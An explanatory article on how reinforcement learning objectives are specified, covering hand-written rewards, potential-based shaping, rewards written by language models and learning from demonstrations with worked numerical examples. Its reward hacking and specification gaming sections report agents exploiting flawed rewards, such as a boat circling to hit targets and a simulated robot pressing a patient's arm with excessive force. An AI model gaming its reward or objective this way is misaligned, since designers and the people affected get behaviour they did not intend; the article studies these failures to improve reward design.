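# Demonstrations, Auxiliary Tasks, Constraints and Goals as Ways to Specify Reinforcement Learning Objectives

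## How is a reinforcement learning agent told what to do?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. A person writes the rule that produces this number, and in the basic version of the method, that rule is the agent's only source of information about its task. The agent gets a score but isn't shown the correct action, whereas in supervised learning a program learns from examples with the right answers attached, such as photos labeled "cat" or "dog".

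Roy points out in the doctoral thesis *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that whoever writes a reward has to be able to rate solutions but doesn't have to know one. The agent's performance also isn't limited by a teacher's skill, and Roy gives the example of the program that surpassed the best human Go player in 2016. But somebody has to turn what they want into a number, which is much harder than it sounds.

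### A character, a target and some lava

Suppose a video game character has to cross a map to reach a target and should avoid the lava in between. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2022) uses a task of this kind, with the aim of training characters in commercial games that no human player controls. A toy version is small enough to work out by hand.

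The *state* is the agent's information about the situation at one moment, here the positions of the character, the target and the lava. An *action* is a move. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and it can be random, for example going north nine times in ten and east otherwise. After each action, the agent receives a new state and a reward from the game. An *episode* is one run from the start until the character reaches the target or time runs out, and a *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in that episode.

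Researchers call this setup a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to contain everything that matters. If the character can run out of energy but the state doesn't include how much is left, a policy that acts only on the state can't ration it.

The agent's objective is the *return*, the sum of rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted. Since both the game and the policy can involve chance, training aims at the average, the expected return:

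J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here π is the policy, sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, R is the *reward function* (the rule that gives the agent a number after each step), and E is the average over the episodes that the policy produces. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks rewards more the later they arrive. Roy's rule of thumb is that rewards count for roughly 1/(1−γ) steps ahead, or 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99.

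Now some numbers. Let the reward be +10 for the step that reaches the target, −1 for a step onto lava and 0 for any other step, with γ at 0.9. A short route takes four steps and touches lava on the second. Its return is

0 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × 0 + 0.729 × 10 = 6.39

A detour that avoids the lava takes six steps. Its only reward comes on the sixth step, so its return is 0.9⁵ × 10, or about 5.90, which is less than the lava route's return. The best policy under this reward therefore crosses the lava, even though the designer added the penalty to prevent that.

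Raising the penalty to 2 fixes this, because the short route then drops to 5.49. Leaving the penalty alone and setting γ to 0.99 also fixes it, because the short route is then worth 8.71 and the detour 9.51. Which behaviour is best therefore depends on both the reward function and the discount factor. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), which proposes a way to check a reward against human preferences, accordingly compares a person's ranking of trajectories with the ranking induced by the two together.

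### From what the designer wants to what the character does

People often use "the objective" to refer to several things that can differ. The designer begins with an intention, such as "cross the map sensibly and don't burn". To judge whether training has worked, the designer needs a *task metric*, a measure of success worth caring about, such as the share of episodes in which the character reaches the target with no more than 1% of its steps on lava. Training itself uses only the reward function, and the policy it produces has its own behaviour, which is the fourth thing "the objective" can refer to.

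*RDA* (2026), a paper on automating reward design, puts the chain into one expression. A learning algorithm L takes an environment E and a reward function R and returns a policy, L(E, R). A score function S then rates how well that policy's behaviour matches an instruction I. Designing a reward means finding the R that makes

S(L(E, R), I)

as large as possible. The designer chooses R but cares about S, and a whole training run stands between the two.

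Problems can arise before anyone writes code, because some intentions are hard to measure. Roy gives the example of an agent that should play a game in an entertaining way. No instrument measures entertainment, and people disagree about what it is and change their minds. The lava metric above has a milder version of this problem, since a character that reaches the target by running backwards in zigzags would still satisfy it.

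When turning the metric into a reward function, the designer can leave something out or, as in the worked example, give it the wrong weight. According to Roy, the designer usually writes a reward that works in the particular situations they imagined, and the agent, exploring a large environment, then reaches situations that nobody imagined.

Even a correct reward function can fail to produce the right behaviour. Most current agents store their policy in a neural network, and Roy and colleagues note that the algorithms for training such networks are not guaranteed to find the best policy. Designers therefore need a reward that leads their particular algorithm to an acceptable policy, which may not be the reward that describes the task most faithfully.

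Training can also fail in a subtler way. Many agents learn a value function, an estimate of the return still to come, and use it to choose their actions. *Reward Function Design*, an introductory guide, explains that training tends to bring this estimate closer to the true reward, but that the two will diverge in situations unlike those seen in training. This is called goal misgeneralisation. If the target was at the eastern edge of every training map, the character might simply have learned to go east, and its scores on those maps would not reveal this.

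### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means earning high reward in a way the designer did not intend. The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people would say the goal is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the course, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

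Measured by its reward, this was an excellent agent. It failed only by a metric that nobody had put into the reward.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formalized such gaps in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* by comparing a proxy reward, which the agent trains on, with a true reward, which captures what the designer wants. The proxy is *unhackable* if raising its expected return can never lower the expected return on the true reward. They proved that this almost never holds. Across all policies, including those that act partly at random, two reward functions that rank policies differently can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, and an agent can learn nothing from a constant reward.

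This is because expected return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with the rewards as the weights. If two reward functions differ in any way that affects how they rank policies, some change of policy will raise one sum and lower the other. In the lava example, if the true penalty is 2 but the designer wrote 1, switching from the detour to the short route raises the proxy return from 5.90 to 6.39 and lowers the true return from 5.90 to 5.49.

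The theorem shows that a harmful change exists among all possible policies, but not that training will find it. A poor algorithm may never find the loophole. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), which surveys around 60 such cases under that name, concludes that a slight error in the reward matters more as algorithms get better at finding unusual solutions.

### Sparse and dense reward

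An obvious response is to reward only what the designer wants. If the character gets +10 at the target and nothing anywhere else, it can't farm points along the way. This is a *sparse reward*, one that comes only at success or failure. It is easy to write but can be hard to learn from, because the agent gets no feedback until it happens to reach the target. If the character picks among four directions at random and only one sequence of twenty moves reaches the target, it will succeed about once in a trillion attempts. The odds are better on real maps, where many routes lead to the same place, but on a large map with a distant target the agent may still train for a very long time without any reward.

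A *dense reward* comes at many steps along the way. For example, the designer might add +1 for every step that brings the character closer to the target. Even a clumsy first attempt then provides information, which can speed up learning dramatically. But if moving away carries no penalty, the character can exploit the reward by stepping back and forth, collecting +1 on every other move. With γ at 0.99 and no time limit, this pacing earns a return of about 50, while walking directly to a target six steps away, where the episode ends, earns about 15.

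*Potential-based shaping*, introduced in 1999, is a known fix for this fault. It gives every state a score, such as closeness to the target, and adds the discounted change in that score to the agent's reward at each step. A step back then cancels the extra reward from the step forward, apart from a small correction for the discount, so the agent gains nothing by pacing. The best policies remain the same as under the sparse reward. However, the fix covers only extra rewards of this form, and it can't correct a sparse reward that was wrong to begin with.

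### Alignment and efficiency

An objective must specify the behaviour that the designer wants (*alignment*) and let an agent learn it in a reasonable amount of time (*efficiency*). Roy treats both as requirements on any reward function and observes that they often conflict. For example, the character's +10 at the target is well aligned, at least as far as arriving goes, but inefficient, while the +1 for every step closer is efficient but badly aligned. Designers mostly look for a compromise by trial and error, and each attempt takes a full training run.

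An alternative to a handwritten reward can speed up learning without better specifying what the agent should learn, or do the reverse, so it helps to judge the two separately. Demonstrations, auxiliary tasks, constraints and goals are four alternatives with large literatures, and each would treat the character differently.

With *demonstrations*, a person plays the map several times, and the agent learns from recordings of the states and usually the actions. It can copy the player's action in each state (*behavioural cloning*) or infer a reward function that would explain the player's behaviour (*inverse reinforcement learning*).

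With *auxiliary tasks*, the character trains on another prediction or behaviour, such as predicting whether its next step will land on lava, as well as on the reward for reaching the target. Its neural network can then learn even from episodes where the character never gets near the target.

With *constraints*, the designer keeps the reward for reaching the target and sets a separate limit on lava, such as spending no more than 1% of steps in it. Training then searches for the highest return within that limit. The most common version adjusts the weight on lava automatically, so the designer doesn't have to guess whether the penalty should be 1 or 2.

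With *goals*, the policy takes the target's location as an input, which lets a single character learn to reach many different places on request. The goal specifies only where the character should end up, so the designer still has to keep it out of the lava along the way.

An agent can also learn from human comparisons. A person watches pairs of short clips and picks the better clip in each pair, and the agent trains on a reward function fitted to those choices.

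## What goes wrong when people write the reward by hand?

People usually write reward functions by trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% said they had designed their latest reward function this way. Few people had studied how this affects the rewards, so the researchers ran two experiments on a game small enough to check every answer.

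### Experts on a small grid

The game, Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a grid of 4 by 4 or 6 by 6 squares, with food in one corner, water in another and some walls in between. An episode lasts 200 steps. The agent is hungry on every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry. A reward function in this game is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

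Booth and colleagues first tested 5,196 reward functions, which they made by letting each of the four numbers take one of nine values and throwing out the combinations that were obviously wrong. They trained agents ten times under each reward function and ranked the functions by how well the agents did on the task metric. Then they changed one training setting and ranked them again. If a good reward were good under any reasonable settings, the two rankings would be similar.

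The rewards ranked very differently when the training settings changed. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones, the match was 0.07 when the discount factor went from 0.99 to 0.8. It was 0.11 after a change to the learning rate, which controls how far each new experience shifts the agent's estimates. The learning rate result is cleaner evidence because the discount factor helps define which policy is best. Switching algorithms had similar effects, with one reward earning a score of 232,055 under one algorithm and 107 under another. Booth and colleagues call this *overfitting*, because a designer who keeps adjusting a reward until the agent behaves well may be fitting it to the quirks of a single algorithm.

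For the second experiment, they gave 30 people with experience in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. They then calculated the best policy for each submitted reward directly, so poor training of the agent can't explain the failures. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 rewards led to the right behaviour, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 rewards (53%) failed to encode the task.

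Overfitting occurred here too. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had tried another reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms, which is a lenient test. Almost all participants (97%) also made the job harder than it had to be by adding hints of their own, even though every available algorithm could learn from the sparse reward, which gives 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry.

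All this evidence comes from one game, and mostly from students in a hurry. Professional teams may do better, though they also have more than four numbers to get right.

### Scoring steps instead of sums

Participants thought aloud as they worked, and the transcripts point to a common mistake. Most of them (83%) chose their numbers by asking how good each situation was in itself. One decided that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, that being both was worst, and that avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. The result was this reward:

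| Situation | Task metric | Participant's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

This reward seems to rank the situations sensibly, but the best policy under it is to drink forever and never eat, because the algorithm adds up the rewards over the whole episode. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking collects 0.3 on most steps. If the food is nine steps away, an agent that goes for it has only a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of getting there before it becomes thirsty, and it loses 1 for every step on the way back that it is both hungry and thirsty.

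Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. One of them described this problem, explaining that an agent given a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would stay at the water instead of looking for food. Yet the reward function this participant submitted gave 0.5 for being in that state, and it failed in the opposite-corner layout.

Designers who forget that the agent maximizes the sum of its rewards can also give it a reason to end an episode too late or too early. Roy and colleagues point out that an agent may put off finishing to collect more bonuses if it gets one on every step, and may look for the quickest way out if every step carries a penalty. Suppose the character loses 1 point per step, to encourage speed, and gains 10 for reaching a target 20 steps away. Without discounting, walking there earns −10. If the lava is one step away and kills the character,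 jumping in earns −1, so the agent scores higher by dying than by reaching the target.

### Choosing the weights

Even a designer who thinks in sums has to decide how much each requirement is worth. With a single lava penalty, the choice between 1 and 2 already decided which route the character took. Roy and colleagues measured how much harder this gets as requirements pile up. Their character had to reach a target while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. The reward was

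R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − w₁ [not looking] − w₂ [in lava] − w₃ [out of energy]

where R rewards progress and arrival, and each bracket equals 1 when the description holds and 0 when it doesn't. They tried seven values for each weight, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained an agent for 3 million steps on every combination. That takes 7 training runs for one requirement, 49 for two and 343 for three. A fourth requirement would bring the total to 2,401.

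When the marker was the only requirement, all seven agents met it, and many also did well at reaching the target. With the marker and lava requirements together, only two of the 49 combinations produced a policy that met both and still did well at reaching the target. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations did.

The jump from one requirement to two probably comes as much from the lava as from the number of requirements. Looking at a marker hardly interferes with walking, but lava lies in the way. If the lava's weight is too low, the agent can earn more reward by ignoring the lava, and if it is too high, the agent neglects the target. The search was also crude, since good weights may lie between the values on the grid and an experienced designer wouldn't try all 343 combinations blindly. Still, nobody can tell from the reward alone which combinations will work, and testing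 each one takes a full training run. Roy and colleagues use this result to argue for constraints, which let the weights be set during training.

### Rewards for driving

Published rewards for practical tasks have had similar problems. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers on training agents to drive and examined ten closely. All eight teams that described their design process had used trial and error. At least 13 of the 19 papers rewarded a style of driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes, as well as its outcomes. These rules of thumb fail in unusual situations. For example, a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver.

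Knox and colleagues then compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Anyone would choose to stay parked, but seven of the nine rewards that the researchers could calculate gave the crash a higher return.

A reward can pass this test and still tolerate far too much risk. To find out how much, they looked for the success rate p at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return, G:

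G(parked) = p × G(arrives) + (1 − p) × G(crashes)

For example, if arriving is worth 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50, then p is 5/6. Driving therefore beats staying parked whenever fewer than one trip in six ends in a crash. To lower that limit to one trip in 10,000, the designer would have to set the reward for crashing to about −100,000.

Under all nine rewards, driving scored higher than staying parked even if the car crashed 2,000 times as often as a rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. Crashes matter less for one of the nine, which was for a racing video game, but that doesn't apply to the other eight.

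One practical argument for small crash penalties is that a new agent crashes constantly, so a realistic penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. Both approaches keep the reward that defines the task separate from whatever helps the agent learn it, as Booth and colleagues also recommend.

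### Checking a reward before training

Comparing the returns of a few trips takes minutes, whereas training an agent can take days. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* turns such comparisons into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how well a person's ranking of some trajectories agrees with their ranking by return. If there are no ties, the score is

(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

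so it runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Take the driving returns above and add a fourth option, a car that arrives 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time. Its expected return is 4, which puts it above staying parked, while most people would put it below. The other five of the six pairs agree, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

In a study with 11 practitioners, participants picked the better of two Hungry Thirsty rewards 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards and 93% of the time when they also saw the scores. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave another 11 practitioners the harder task of tuning eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Agents trained on rewards from the group with scores landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the group without them. The size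 of that gap is very uncertain because one group had only six people and the other five. The work also remained tedious, as participants with the score still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times without it.

The score depends on which trajectories the person ranks. If none of them exploits the loophole that an agent later finds, a bad reward can get a perfect score.

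### Potential-based shaping

Designers often add extra rewards to guide an agent that would otherwise learn too slowly. This practice, called *reward shaping*, has a long record of backfiring. Brown University course slides from 2024 give the example of an agent that must ride a bicycle to a destination and gets extra reward for keeping its balance. If turning towards the destination risks a fall, the best policy may be to ride in circles. Similarly, a robot footballer with a reward for getting the ball may keep touching it instead of scoring.

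Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced potential-based shaping, which avoids this, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Each state s has a score Φ(s), its *potential*, and a step from s to s′ earns an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode of n steps, the discounted sum of these extras is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

The γΦ(s₁) from the first step cancels against the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) from the second cancels against the third, and so on. Only the two ends survive:

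γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the designer sets the potential of the final state to 0, this leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. The agent can't influence that state, so shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount, and the best policies stay the best. If the task never ends, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks towards zero as long as the potentials don't grow without limit.

Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of extra reward for moving between states is guaranteed to preserve the best policies, apart from rescaling the whole reward, unless the designer knows more about the environment or its rewards.

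The pacing character shows the difference. Put the target six steps away, with +10 for reaching it and γ at 0.99, and let the potential be minus the distance to the target. The returns are then as follows:

| Behaviour | Target reward only | Plus 1 for each step closer | Plus potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks straight to the target | 9.51 | 15.36 | 15.51 |
| Paces back and forth forever | 0 | 50.25 | 6.00 |
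| Stands still forever | 0 | 0 | 6.00 |

With the naive bonus, pacing easily beats walking straight to the target. With shaping, a step from distance 6 to distance 5 earns 1.05 and the step back loses 0.94. Because of the discount, the pair is worth slightly more than zero (about 0.12), so a loop does earn something, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also points out. But pacing's gains add up to exactly 6, and walking straight to the target also earns 6 from shaping, so walking still beats pacing by 9.51, just as it did without shaping.

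### The last state of an episode

Setting the final state's potential to zero is easy to forget. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains intuitively why it is needed. On each step, the agent gives back the potential it received on the step before. No step follows the last one, so the agent keeps any potential the final state has.

Suppose the designer scores each square as 50 minus its distance to the target, so that every score on the map is positive, and sets γ to 0.9. The character again starts six steps from the target, but now there is a deep pit of lava one step ahead, and falling in ends the episode. If the designer forgets the zero, the pit earns

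0.9 × 45 − 44 = −3.5

while a safe six-step walk to the target earns

0.9⁶ × 50 − 44 + 0.9⁵ × 10 = −11.5

The best policy is to jump into the pit. If both endings have a potential of 0, jumping into the pit earns −44 and reaching the target earns −38.1, so the character walks to the target.

The same care is needed when an experiment cuts episodes off after a fixed number of steps, since the character may be anywhere at the cutoff. Some researchers deliberately don't set the final potential to zero. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) does this because the leftover potential can speed up learning, and relies on the rest of its procedure to recover the best policy.

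### What shaping can't repair

Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, even when the original reward is wrong. If the lava penalty is too small, the optimal policy still crosses the lava after shaping, because shaping adds the same constant to the returns of the short route and the detour.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee faster learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) that, for simple agents that keep their value estimates in a table, shaping has the same effect as adding the potentials to the starting estimates. The potential therefore serves as a first guess at the return still to come, and the agent has to unlearn a bad guess, such as one based on straight-line distance in a maze. On a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that this form of shaping learned only marginally faster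 than ordinary shaping, but was much less sensitive to the size of the extra rewards, so the designer has somewhat less tuning to do. Auxiliary tasks, another way to speed up learning, usually act on the agent's neural network without changing the reward.

The theorem also covers only optimal policies. An agent with a neural network may learn a worse policy, and shaping can change which one it learns.

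### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now do much of the trial and error. In Eureka, a 2024 system, a language model reads the task description and the simulator's code, then writes a batch of reward functions as short programs. The system trains a policy with each reward, keeps the reward whose policy scores best, and gives the model feedback for writing the next batch. In one run on a task where a robot arm presses a button, the best of eight rewards led to success 89% of the time and the worst never did. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports that rewards from such systems typically far surpass human-written ones.

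That paper introduces BIRD, a benchmark that runs these systems under the same conditions. It compares six published methods on 21 simulated robot tasks, with the same language model writing all the rewards. REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks, and the other methods were hard to tell apart. The paper also tests 30 design choices, some from earlier papers and some new. Only four clearly helped, and they were simple, such as summarizing the feedback for the language model or keeping the version of a policy that earned the most reward during training. Adding a few simple choices to an existing method produced better results than all six published methods.

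Higher scores didn't always mean better behaviour. Two of the researchers watched 257 video clips of trained agents and rated whether each agent completed its task and whether it did so naturally, meaning as they would expect. Two tasks from a benchmark called HumanoidBench require a simulated humanoid to walk or crawl. Of 67 policies trained for these tasks, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, the hand-written reward that comes with the benchmark. The raters judged all nine unnatural, and some flailed wildly. The researchers then wrote two simple scripts, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place, and these earned about as much. The fault lay in the reference reward, which gave high scores to these movements regardless of who or what had designed the training reward.

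In another task, a robot has to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the reference reward while pressing on the simulated patient's arm with a force that peaked above 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

The study had only two raters, and both knew its purpose. They agreed fairly well on whether an agent had completed its task (a correlation of 0.83) but less well on naturalness (0.54). They agreed more about the humanoids, which got the lowest possible score in 70 of 73 naturalness ratings. Across all the tasks, though, the raters rated only 11 of the 75 clips they judged to show a completed task as clearly unnatural.

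Language models therefore take over only part of the job. In the expression S(L(E, R), I), they search for the reward R, but somebody still has to supply the score S that tells a good policy from a bad one. On HumanoidBench, S was itself a hand-written reward, with the usual faults of one. *RDA* avoids this by using a vision model to judge frames from a video of the agent. But video doesn't show how hard a robot is pressing. In the BIRD study, such a judge was also least accurate on the best policies, where its ratings were off by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.23 for the human raters. These errors are measured against the benchmark's own score, which may itself be wrong.

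Better instructions may not help much either. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, asked a language model to write rewards for simulated pandemic rules, insulin doses and highway driving. Even with an extremely detailed description of the correct reward, the model often wrote one that was no better aligned than what it wrote without the description. It worked better to have language models choose what to measure, such as hospital capacity or the severity of a lockdown, and then to set the weights by asking for preferences between pairs of imagined outcomes. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, propose a similar division of labour, and choose each question so that the answer rules out about half of the remaining possible weights. In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' experiments, though,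 the answers came from a known reward function or another language model, so the experiments don't show how well people would answer such questions.

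## What does an agent learn when it copies demonstrations?

Someone who can't write a good reward for a task may still be able to do it. A player who would struggle to set reward weights for lava, energy and speed can still walk the character across the map. Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning to train a policy on recordings of such play, without a reward function.

### From recordings to a policy

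Suppose a player crosses the map 50 times in 20 steps each, and the game records the state and the player's move at every step. That gives 1,000 pairs. Cloning treats each pair as a separate training example, with the player's move as the right answer. A neural network takes in a state and puts out a probability for each move, and training adjusts the network's parameters θ to make this loss as small as possible:

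L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ)

N is the number of pairs, and π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability the policy gives to the player's move aᵢ in state sᵢ. A pair adds 0.105 to the sum if that probability is 90%, 0.69 if it is 50% and 4.6 if it is 1%, so confident mistakes add the most. After training, the policy chooses moves on its own.

When actions are continuous, such as the angle of a joystick, a common loss is the squared difference between the policy's action and the player's. This loss can produce a bad policy when players act differently in the same state. If half the recordings pass the lava on the left and half on the right, the angle with the smallest squared error is the average, which points straight at the lava. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, lists this averaging as a separate problem. Many recent robot policies use diffusion models, which can generate different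 actions for the same state.

### What a recording contains

A demonstration shows how to do something as well as the result. *Physical AI* gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup, which is easy to show but hard to write down. Demonstrations also show the order in which to do things. If the player always collects energy before going near the lava, an agent that copies the player well will too. Demonstrations even convey norms that nobody thought to state. For example, players don't run backwards in zigzags, so an agent that copies them well won't either.

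The recordings don't include the player's reasons, however. If the player goes round the north side of the lava, the recordings don't show whether they were avoiding the lava, following a path or acting out of habit, so it's unclear what the character should do when the north side is blocked. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover such reasons. Recordings of a careful player also don't show how to recover from failures such as stepping in lava, because the player never does so. And 50 crossings will probably not include an enemy that appears once in a thousand games.

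The loss can't reveal these gaps, because it measures agreement only in states that the player visited.

### Compounding error

Suppose the agent makes the wrong move 1% of the time in states like those in the demonstrations, and an episode lasts 100 steps. If it corrects every error immediately, it makes an average of 100 × 0.01 = 1 wrong move per episode.

Now suppose that the first error takes the character somewhere the player never went, and it never finds its way back. The chance that it is still on course after t steps is 0.99ᵗ, so the expected number of bad steps is

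(1 − 0.99) + (1 − 0.99²) + … + (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) ≈ 37

Both copies have the same error rate on the recordings, but one never recovers from an error. Researchers call the growth of small errors *compounding error*, and it gets worse as the task gets longer. At an error rate of 0.1%, the copy that never recovers takes about 5 bad steps in 100 but about 19 in 200.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a general limit on the damage. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, let C(π) be the expected total cost of a policy over T steps, and let ε be the copy's error rate in the states the expert visits. Then

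C(copy) ≤ C(expert) + T²ε

One factor of T is the number of chances to make an error, and the other is the number of steps that an error can spoil. Some tasks do show this quadratic growth. With T at 100 and ε at 1%, the bound is 100, so it doesn't rule out every step going wrong.

### Asking the expert again

The obvious remedy is to find out what the expert would do in the states where the copy ends up. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, turned this into an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

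1. The expert plays, and a first policy trains on the recordings.
2. The policy plays, and its mistakes take it to new states.
3. The expert labels those states with the actions they would have chosen.
4. A new policy trains on all the data collected so far.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the designer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

In early rounds, the expert can also choose some of the actions in step 2, so that a poor policy doesn't fill the dataset with useless states.

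With enough rounds, and under some technical conditions on the loss, DAgger finds a policy with

C(copy) ≤ C(expert) + uTε′ + a constant

Here ε′ is the lowest error rate that any single policy could achieve on the states from all the rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. If the expert can always get back on course within two steps, u is about 2 and the extra cost grows only linearly with T. But if a wrong move drops the character into a deadly pit, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again. DAgger teaches the policy to recover from mistakes, so it has no theoretical advantage when recovery is impossible.

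Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on the racing game Super Tux Kart, where the track floats in space and the kart can fall off. A person served as the expert, and a very simple policy steered from a 25 by 19 pixel image. Plain cloning didn't improve with more laps of expert driving, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained few recoveries from mistakes. After 15 rounds of one lap each, the policy trained with DAgger never drove off the track.

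In Super Mario Bros., the cloned Mario often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the demonstrations didn't show what to do next to one. DAgger's policies got stuck in the same places at first, but the expert labelled those situations with the actions it would take, and later policies learned to get out. The best DAgger policy travelled about 3,000 units on stages roughly 4,250 units long.

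Labeling takes expert time. A lap of Tux Kart gave about 1,000 images at five per second, so 15 laps take about 50 minutes. That is manageable for a person, although the expert has to keep choosing steering angles that the kart doesn't follow. The Mario experiment used 5,000 data points in each of 20 rounds, or 100,000 in total. Its expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. Labeling that many points would be much harder for a person, and on a real road someone would also have to sit in the car while it made mistakes.

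### Does a longer task need more demonstrations?

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that cloning with the logarithmic loss above can do much better than the quadratic bound suggests. That bound had long been a standard argument against plain cloning.

Their argument looks at whole episodes. If the copy matches the expert on every step, it loses nothing. If it deviates anywhere, it loses at most R, the largest possible total reward. Its expected loss is therefore at most R times the chance of deviating at some point in an episode, and that chance shrinks as the number of recorded episodes n grows. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, they proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

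J(expert) − J(copy) ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

J is the expected undiscounted return, and |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. Episode length doesn't appear in the bound. On a map with 100 squares and four moves, there are 4¹⁰⁰ policies that assign one move to each square. About 11,400 recorded crossings then guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the copy loses no more than a tenth of R. This is very pessimistic, since seeing the player's move once on every square would be enough. But the number of crossings required is the same whether each takes 50 steps or 500.

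The result holds only if the learner's set of policies includes the expert's, the policy is shared across time steps, as it is in nearly all practical work, and R stays fixed as episodes get longer. If the agent can earn up to 1 on every step, R grows with episode length, and the loss grows linearly instead of quadratically. If the expert acts partly at random, the error shrinks more slowly, with the square root of n. Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the policies, no algorithm that queries the expert during training can improve on cloning in every case.

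The experiments agree with the theory. Copies of agents that controlled a simulated walking robot and played the Atari game BeamRider got no worse as episodes became longer. But each expert was a neural network and its copy had the same architecture, so the copy could represent the expert exactly, which isn't guaranteed when the expert is human.

*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) studied tasks in which the agent sees only part of the state. Cloning's error grew strongly with task length, and DAgger's grew less. The paper suggests that errors may compound mainly because the copy can't represent its expert, rather than because there are too few recordings. For example, a player who sees the whole map may turn early to avoid lava that a policy with a view of three squares can't see yet, and more recordings won't let the policy see it.

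### When actions are continuous

An agent that copies demonstrations can exactly match a choice among four moves, but it will almost never exactly match a joystick angle. An argument that counts any deviation as a failed episode therefore gives no useful guarantee for continuous actions like joystick angles. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that tiny deviations can grow exponentially.

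They constructed tasks that look harmless. The expert's actions vary smoothly with the state, and disturbances die out by themselves, both when the expert is in control and when nobody is. A learner can get a small error ε on the expert's states. Yet for any method that produces a similarly simple policy, there is a task of this kind on which the copy's error over H steps is at least about

1.05ᴴ × ε

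until it reaches a ceiling. The factor is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200.

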